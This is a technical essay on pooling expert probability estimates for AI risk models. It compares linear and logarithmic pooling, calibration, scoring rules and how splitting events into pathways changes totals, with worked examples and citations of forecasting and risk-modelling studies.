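The problem seems to persist when models answer related questions separately, a setting in which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes inconsistency as the norm. Its example is a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%.

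*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of parts with wholes, although it concerns classification rather than forecasting. Two decision models, Jev and Laya, each sorted 2,500 short texts, such as customer requests, into broad categories and, in a separate question, into specific ones. Joy added up the probabilities of the specific labels within each broad category and compared the totals with the probabilities the models gave the broad categories directly. To make them match, an average of 22% to 35% of the probability would have to move between categories for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% for Laya. The probabilities within each question added up to 100%, so checking those sums would not have revealed the mismatch.

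The study also compared choosing a specific label directly with going through the broad categories. On one dataset, the better method depended on the model. Combining the probabilities through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a similar model with separate yes-or-no questions about three exclusive outcomes. The three probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, by 14 percentage points on average. Some of the study's inconsistencies may have come from wording rather than logic, since two ways of phrasing the opposite of an event gave answers that differed by 6 points on average. An analyst who runs the part-whole test should therefore also reword the question about the whole, to see how much the answer changes when nothing has been split.

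The total can be much further from 100% when each model sees only one outcome. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four models which kind of company would have the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026. Each model judged one of four categories without knowing about the others, and the probabilities added up to 250%. Three remedies failed or made the problem worse: letting the models look up information, telling them their questions belonged to a partition, and asking another model to combine the answers. Averaging avoids the problem if every model answers every question consistently, but it requires several times as many queries.

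Reasoning and computing tools may help models give consistent probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models related forecasting questions, both in separate chats and together in one chat. They also tested how models revise probabilities when given new evidence. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code. But a model can check its sums only if it has all the figures, and an analyst filling in a risk model may ask about one node at a time.

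In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of language models to estimate the nodes of risk models. They note that letting a panelist remember its earlier answers makes related estimates more coherent but less independent. Their panels predicted AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two strongest models. They require estimates to be calibrated and to respond to evidence, but don't require the parts to agree with the whole. A panel could therefore meet both requirements and still give a different total when the analyst splits a node.

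### SaferAI's rules for splitting nodes

Murray and colleagues want each step to be easy enough for an expert to estimate, and they want the model to cover every distinct way AI could affect it. Other rules limit the splitting. The team avoids steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, steps an attack could succeed without, and steps that could fail only for reasons the model has already counted. It also leaves a node whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than letting the expert consider all the routes at once.

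The fault-tree experiments are relevant to the team's worry that a list of pathways will miss some that an expert judging the whole step would have allowed for. A gate in a risk model can include a "leak" term for every route the analyst hasn't listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, so unlisted routes contribute nothing to the total. The mechanics at least had a branch for all other problems, even if they gave it too little weight. Splitting a node without a leak term can therefore lower the total by leaving routes out, while also raising it by drawing attention to the listed ones.

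They also worry that experts may picture different mechanisms at different nodes. Suppose an attacker must get into a network and then reach its most sensitive files. Deceiving an employee has a 60% chance of getting the attacker in, and then a 10% chance of leading to the files. Stealing an administrator's password has a 10% chance of getting the attacker in, and then a 50% chance of leading to the files. The first attack therefore has a 6% chance of success and the second has a 5% chance. An expert who thinks of the employee at the first node and the administrator at the second will give 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. Sampling one expert at a time doesn't prevent this, because a single expert can make the mistake.

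Most of SaferAI's splits are into sequential steps, so the diagnostic test uses the product of the expert's step probabilities instead of a sum. The bias can then run the other way. Suppose an expert believes that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, which gives the whole attack a 35% chance. If the sampling model's pull toward 50% applied here with the same strength as before, the expert would say 36% for the whole attack but about 86% for each step, and the step probabilities would multiply to 23%.

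Murray and colleagues tested their simulated experts for a different kind of consistency by giving them scores from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities. They found that the resulting estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. They could also test consistency between parts and wholes by asking each expert for the chance that the entire attack succeeds. That would add one question for each level of AI capability to a survey that already takes up to a month.

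## Choosing a pooling rule and a level of detail

If a regulator tolerates at most a 15% chance of serious harm, the AI system in the running example fails when the analyst pools serious harm logarithmically as a single event (20%) but passes when the analyst lists the two pathways separately (13%). The analyst's choice of events can therefore change the verdict even when the experts' opinions stay the same.

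The pooled probability falls below 15% only if the harm affinity is about 0.7 or less. One split is enough if the experts divide the harm 86–14 and 14–86. If they divide it 80–20 and 20–80, one split gives 16.7%, but splitting each pathway again with the same level of disagreement gives 13.8%.

The analyst may have good reasons for each split but may also have a stake in the answer. Jackson and colleagues report that some participants in their workshop wanted AI developers to build at least the baseline risk models, with outside evaluators checking them. They also note that developers have strong commercial incentives to play down their systems' risks. Checking the arithmetic does not protect against this bias, because the analyst chooses which events to list.

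### What AI risk studies use

Recent AI risk studies use several pooling rules, sometimes within one project. Murray and colleagues sample one expert's whole model at a time, which amounts to a linear pool. Lorenz and Fritz take the mean of their simulated experts' single-number estimates, the median for skewed quantities, and an equal-weight mixture when the panel gives percentiles. When they repeated SaferAI's ransomware survey with language models, they compared the panels by their medians, even for probability nodes. Multiplying those medians together could give a different total from the one SaferAI's method would give for the same answers.

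The pooled result also depends on what the analyst takes from each expert. Murray and colleagues point out that experts tend to report the value they think most likely, and that the average of these values across experts isn't a meaningful statistic of the pooled distribution. An expert with a skewed view of a node might name 10% as the most likely value when the mean of their distribution is 17%. The team therefore fits a distribution to each expert's answers before pooling.

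The workshop report doesn't recommend a rule for pooling expert probabilities, but it favors using several risk models together and mentions Bayesian model averaging, which climate scientists and epidemiologists use to combine forecasts. This method is a linear pool in which each model's weight is its posterior probability, so with fixed weights, splitting or merging events doesn't change the totals. But the weights are normally based on how well each model predicted past outcomes, and the catastrophes in question have not happened.

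Jackson and colleagues report skepticism among the participants about whether the available data justify complex models. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make results very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Their report's research priorities include criteria for choosing a level of detail and methods for combining the outputs of several models.

It also suggests that two models with different totals can still be useful if they rank interventions in the same order. But with a logarithmic pool, the level of detail can change the ranking too, as it did when splitting misuse made loss of control look like the more likely pathway.

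### The price of averaging

Linear pooling avoids these shifts, but it tends to produce underconfident forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average of several calibrated forecasters' probabilities is generally not calibrated.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a different test result. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each forecaster says 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, so both are calibrated.

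| What the forecasters say | Share of cases | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both say 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When both tests agree, the evidence is stronger than either forecaster knows, but the average stays at 80% or 20%. A common penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecaster alone has an average penalty of 0.160. Averaging their forecasts lowers it to 0.131, and someone who knew both results would have 0.118, so averaging achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

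Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, traces the general result to a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, which covered two forecasters. Later papers, including one by Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010, extended it to any number. It has a short proof. Let Y be the outcome, X₁ to Xₙ the forecasts, and X their weighted average, and let E stand for the long-run average over many cases. Calibration implies that E(Y × X₁) = E(X₁²), and the same holds for each of the other forecasters. Taking the weighted average of these equations gives

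E(Y × X) = w₁ × E(X₁²) + … + wₙ × E(Xₙ²) > E(X²)

The inequality holds because an average of squares exceeds the square of the average unless the numbers are equal. If X were calibrated, E(Y × X) would equal E(X²), so X is not calibrated. The direction of the inequality shows that X varies too little, since a straight line fitted to the outcomes rises by more than one point for each one-point rise in X.

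Satopää explains the loss in terms of shared and private information. Suppose two forecasters of a quantity share one piece of information and each also have one private piece. All three pieces are independent and equally informative. The ideal forecast would give every piece full weight, but the average gives full weight only to the shared piece and half weight to each private piece. The best fixed weights are two-thirds for each forecaster, which add up to more than one. These raise the weight on each private piece from half to two-thirds, and this improvement outweighs the error from giving the shared piece a weight of one and a third.

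Averaging therefore does little harm when everyone relies on the same information. Simulated panels may be an example. Lorenz and Fritz gave all their panelists the same evidence, and the first-round estimates of different personas running on the same language model differed by only 2.4 percentage points. The panels' mean estimates of AI agents' success rates were also well calibrated. For the two leading models, individual estimates missed by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, but when the researchers grouped similar estimates, the groups' averages were off by only 1.6 to 4.1 points. However, panelists who all know the same things also have little private information to pool. Averaging is likely to do more harm in a panel of specialists from different fields.

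Other common averages have the same weakness. In the example of the two tests, the median and the geometric mean of odds also give 80% when both forecasters say 80%. Satopää proves that a rule cannot use all the information in the forecasts if its result always falls strictly between the highest and lowest forecasts when they differ. The proof assumes that the forecasters have finite information and sometimes disagree. Underconfidence is therefore a poor reason to replace a linear pool with averaged log odds on a yes-or-no question. A logarithmic pool on a longer list can give a result outside the range of the experts' figures, as with the 13%, but this happens because the experts disagree about pathways.

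The usual remedy is to push the average further from 50%. This improved the accuracy of averaged forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts about world events. But the correction makes the result depend on the level of detail again. For example, squaring the odds of the linear pool lowers the probability of serious harm from 20% to 5.9% if the analyst treats it as one event. If the analyst splits it into two 10% pathways and squares the odds of each, each falls to 1.2%, for a total of 2.4%.

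For rare harms, the correction can move the estimate in the wrong direction. An average of calibrated forecasts is too close to the event's base rate, which may be far from 50%. Suppose a harm has a base rate of 1%, and two experts with independent evidence both say 5%. Their combined evidence implies a probability of about 21.5%, because each has found evidence that the harm is more likely than usual. Squaring the odds would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.3%.

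### What forecasting records show

Evidence from real forecasts tends to favor averaging log odds over averaging probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that linear pooling is far more common but that logarithmic pooling often does better, citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) cites that study and a 2021 analysis by Jaime Sevilla as evidence that logarithmic pooling performs very well on real data.

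These results provide little evidence about splitting and merging, because forecasting tournaments consist mostly of yes-or-no questions, for which the marginalization property barely restricts the choice of pooling rule. A more relevant test would use questions with at least three exclusive outcomes, pool the forecasts both before and after merging some of the outcomes, and score the pooled forecasts at each level of detail. It would also need many rare events, since risk models mostly deal with them.

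Neyman and Roughgarden argue on theoretical grounds that the logarithmic pool succeeds because confident forecasts have more influence on the result. In one of their examples, two calibrated experts have each found strong evidence against a different outcome.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.04% | 49.98% | 49.98% |
| Expert 2 | 49.98% | 0.04% | 49.98% |
| Linear pool | 25.0% | 25.0% | 49.98% |
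| Logarithmic pool | 2.7% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

The logarithmic pool sensibly gives the third outcome a very high probability, but only 49.98% if the analyst merges the first two outcomes. Keeping those two outcomes separate is useful here because each very low probability reflects real evidence.

An expert who is merely overconfident has just as much influence. Pooling a one-in-a-million forecast logarithmically with another expert's 50% gives 0.1%. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if such extreme forecasts can be arbitrarily wrong, no method of learning the experts' weights from their past performance can guarantee results close to those of the best fixed weights. They obtain a guarantee by assuming that the experts are calibrated, or at least never understate an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. If a catastrophe has never happened, there is no record for checking whether an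 expert's one-in-a-million estimate meets that condition.

### Matching the pool to a scoring rule

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to start from how somebody will judge the forecast. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probabilities they reported and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters can expect the highest reward by reporting what they actually believe. The two best-known proper rules, for a forecast p when cell C turns out to be true, are

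logarithmic score = ln p(C)

quadratic score = 2 × p(C) − [p(C₁)² + … + p(Cₘ)²]

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule with a pooling rule. They calculate how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes with each cell's probability. The pooled forecast is the one whose rates equal the weighted average of the experts' rates, apart from the same constant added to every cell. For the quadratic score, the rate for cell C is 2 × p(C), so averaging the rates means averaging the probabilities, which is linear pooling. For the logarithmic score, the rate is ln p(C) + 1, so averaging the rates means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which leads to the logarithmic pool.

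They justify the match with a payment scheme. A client pays the analyst the pooled forecast's score, and the analyst pays each expert that expert's own score times their weight. The matching pool gives the analyst the largest guaranteed profit, and that profit is the same whatever happens. The three-cell running example shows how this works.

| Scoring rule | Pool | Profit if misuse or loss of control occurs | Profit if no serious harm occurs |
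|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic (13% for harm) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Logarithmic | Linear (20%) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Quadratic | Linear (20%) | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Quadratic | Logarithmic (13%) | −0.16 | 0.047 |

For anyone who prefers the logarithmic score, this seems to support the 13% figure only if the client scores the forecast on which pathway occurs. If the client cares only whether a serious harm occurs, there are two cells and both experts give the same forecast. Under either scoring rule, 20% then guarantees a profit of zero, and any other figure risks a loss. The argument therefore supports 20% for a regulator who has set a limit on serious harm as a whole.

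Choosing a score also means deciding how much differences between small probabilities matter. As Neyman and Roughgarden explain, someone who uses the logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while someone who uses the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. Even for rare catastrophes, the linear pool may be the better fit if the model's output is expected damage, as in SaferAI's cyber models. Each expert's figure is then proportional to their probability, so the linear pool gives the average of the experts' figures. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and two experts put its probability at 1% and 0.1%. Their expected losses are $10 billion and $1 billion. The linear pool gives the average, $5.5 billion, while the logarithmic pool gives $3.2 billion.

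### Procedures for a panel

An analyst can use several procedures to limit how much the level of detail affects the pooled probability. The table shows the pooled probability of serious harm under each procedure, before and after the analyst splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological attacks, about which the experts again disagree 90–10 and 10–90.

| Procedure | Misuse left whole | Misuse split |
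|---|---|---|
| Average whole expert models | 20% | 20% |
| Pool logarithmically on the listed pathways | 13.0% | 10.7% |
| Pool serious harm first, then divide it among pathways | 20% | 20% |
| Pool misuse first, then everything else | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Pool logarithmically at two levels and report both | 20% and 13.0% | 20% and 10.7% |

**Averaging whole expert models** gives totals that don't depend on how the analyst divides the harm, as long as each expert is consistent. It also works for sequential steps and overlapping pathways, where averaging node by node fails. Its drawbacks are some underconfidence and a heavy workload for the panel. For one ransomware model, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models in the study, they used simulated experts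 to estimate the effect of AI.

The analyst can keep the logarithmic pool by fixing one partition in advance. The analyst publishes the list of cells before the experts answer, pools only on that list, and gets every total by adding up the pooled probabilities of its cells. All the figures in the model are then consistent, and nobody can choose the list after seeing which one gives a convenient answer.

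The list still affects the result. A list that divides harm more finely than its absence will still tend to produce a low probability of harm. Separate teams would also need to use the same list to get comparable results. Jackson and colleagues suggest building risk models from shared components. They consider MITRE ATT&CK a good starting point for cybersecurity, but know of no equivalent for loss of control or for chemical and biological threats. They also report general agreement that important new evidence, such as a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. If an update adds a pathway, the pooled figure can change even if every expert's total stays the same. Publishing the updated results on both the old and new lists would let readers separate the effect of the new list from changes in the experts' judgments.

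**Pooling basic events first** is the premise-based approach in Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (2017). The analyst chooses some events as premises and pools each one using only the experts' probabilities for that event. These pooled probabilities then constrain the probabilities of all other events. For example, a group might pool its probabilities for rain and for heat, then work out the probability that both occur from those two figures and an estimate of how closely the two are related. This imitates how a person reasons from simpler judgments to more complicated ones.

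It also gives a reason to distrust some kinds of agreement. Dietrich and List note that a consensus about a complex event can be spurious if people disagree on its basis. The AI experts' shared 20% is arguably an example, since one expects misuse and the other loss of control. But treating the pathways as premises doesn't let the analyst use a logarithmic pool. If the premises are misuse, loss of control, no serious harm and their opposites, Dietrich and List's theorems again require linear pooling, which gives a total of 20%.

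The approach gives the analyst more freedom when there are fewer premises. An analyst could make serious harm the only premise, along with its opposite. The geometric mean of odds then puts serious harm at 20%, and pooling the experts' probabilities for each pathway given harm divides this into 10% for misuse and 10% for loss of control. No later split can change the total, which suits a regulator whose limit applies to serious harm as a whole. But if the analyst starts with misuse, the same method puts misuse at 6.3%. Pooling the experts' probabilities of loss of control given no misuse adds 6.5%, for a total of 12.8%.

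The choice of premise therefore matters as much as the choice of partition, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies the basic events. They consider the option of counting an event as basic if a simple sentence can express it, without words like "or". This test would accept "serious harm" but reject "misuse or loss of control", although they are the same event in the example. A limit written into a regulation at least gives the analyst an independent reason to choose the event it names.

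**Pooling at two levels and reporting the gap** takes only one extra calculation. If the limit is 10% or 25%, the figures of 13% and 20% lead to the same verdict, so the level of detail doesn't affect the decision. If the limit is 15%, the regulator can see that the verdict depends on which list of events is used. The gap also measures how much the experts disagree, since the ratio of the odds after splitting the harm to the odds before is the affinity. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for comparing whole risk models, since a difference between them can show which assumptions matter most.

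This procedure doesn't tell the regulator which figure to use. A small gap can also be misleading, because opposite shifts may cancel out. For a limit on total harm, 20% is easier to defend than 13%, because both experts gave that figure and the Bayesian arguments for logarithmic pooling don't justify a lower one on a list of pathways. The analyst can therefore report the linear pool as the main result and use the logarithmic pool to show how much the experts disagree.

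### Experts who answered at different levels of detail

All these procedures assume that every expert has answered the same questions, which is rarely true when an analyst collects probabilities from published work. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, imagines one climate scientist who gives a probability that the sea will rise by at least 60 cm by 2100, and another who gives separate probabilities for 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm.

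Sometimes the missing figures follow from the others. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen. One expert gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, and another gives the first two 20% and 60% and says nothing about the third. The second expert is committed to 20% for the third outcome. Pettigrew argues that filling in a figure like this should never change the pooled result, a principle called Extension Invariance.

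| Treatment of the missing figure | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available figures and rescale | 13.0% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Find the consistent probabilities closest to the available figures, by squared distance | 11.3% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
| Fill in 20%, then average | 15% | 50% | 35% |

The first two methods violate the principle. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the second, and Pettigrew proves that replacing squared distance with any other smooth distance measure doesn't solve the problem.

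One objection to Extension Invariance is that people may change their minds when they consider an outcome they had left out. Pettigrew replies that the principle concerns what the experts' present answers commit them to, not what they would say if asked more questions. That is a fair defense of the principle, but the filled-in figure may still be a poor prediction of the answer the expert would give, because people often raise an event's total probability when they see its parts.

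If the known probabilities don't determine the missing ones, Pettigrew recommends filling in each expert's missing probabilities in the least opinionated way, then applying whatever pooling rule the analyst prefers. The least opinionated way is the one that gives the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. For example, if there are three outcomes and one expert gives only a probability of 80% for the first, while another gives only 80% for the second, their completed opinions are 80%, 10% and 10%, and 10%, 80% and 10%. A linear pool with equal weights then gives 45%, 45% and 10%. The method is meant to avoid attributing opinions to people that they never expressed, which matters when the result will stand as the view of a scientific community or a company.

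The drawback is that the "least opinionated" completion depends on the list of cells. Suppose Expert 1 gives 18% to misuse and 2% to loss of control, while Expert 2 says only that serious harm has a probability of 20%. The even completion gives Expert 2 10% for each pathway, and the linear pool gives misuse 14%. If the analyst then splits misuse into two kinds of attack, the even completion divides Expert 2's 20% among three harmful cells, which gives misuse 13.3%. The pooled probability of misuse rises to 15.7%, although Expert 2 has said nothing about misuse. The total for serious harm stays at 20% only because the pool is linear. A logarithmic pool would give 18.3% before the new split, because the even division differs from Expert 1's, even though Expert 2 never stated it.

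Another approach doesn't fill in the missing probabilities. The analyst chooses the distribution with the highest average expected logarithmic score, calculating each expert's expected score from that expert's own probabilities and only on the cells that expert used. If everyone used the same cells, the result is a linear pool. In the earlier example, this approach gives 18% for misuse and 2% for loss of control, because both experts accept a total of 20% and only Expert 1 says how to divide it. Splitting misuse further doesn't change these figures.

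This approach does badly with outcomes that nobody mentioned. In the example where each expert gives 80% to a different outcome, it assigns 50% to each of those two outcomes and zero to the third, although neither expert ruled the third out. Pettigrew rejects a related method because it produces the same answer. In a risk model, the outcome given zero probability might be an unusual pathway that the experts had grouped with other cases.

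The analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by asking every expert for the total probability of the event that the decision depends on. Experts who also have views about the pathways can add them. The analyst can then pool the totals linearly without inventing any figures, and may only need to guess how the total divides among the pathways.
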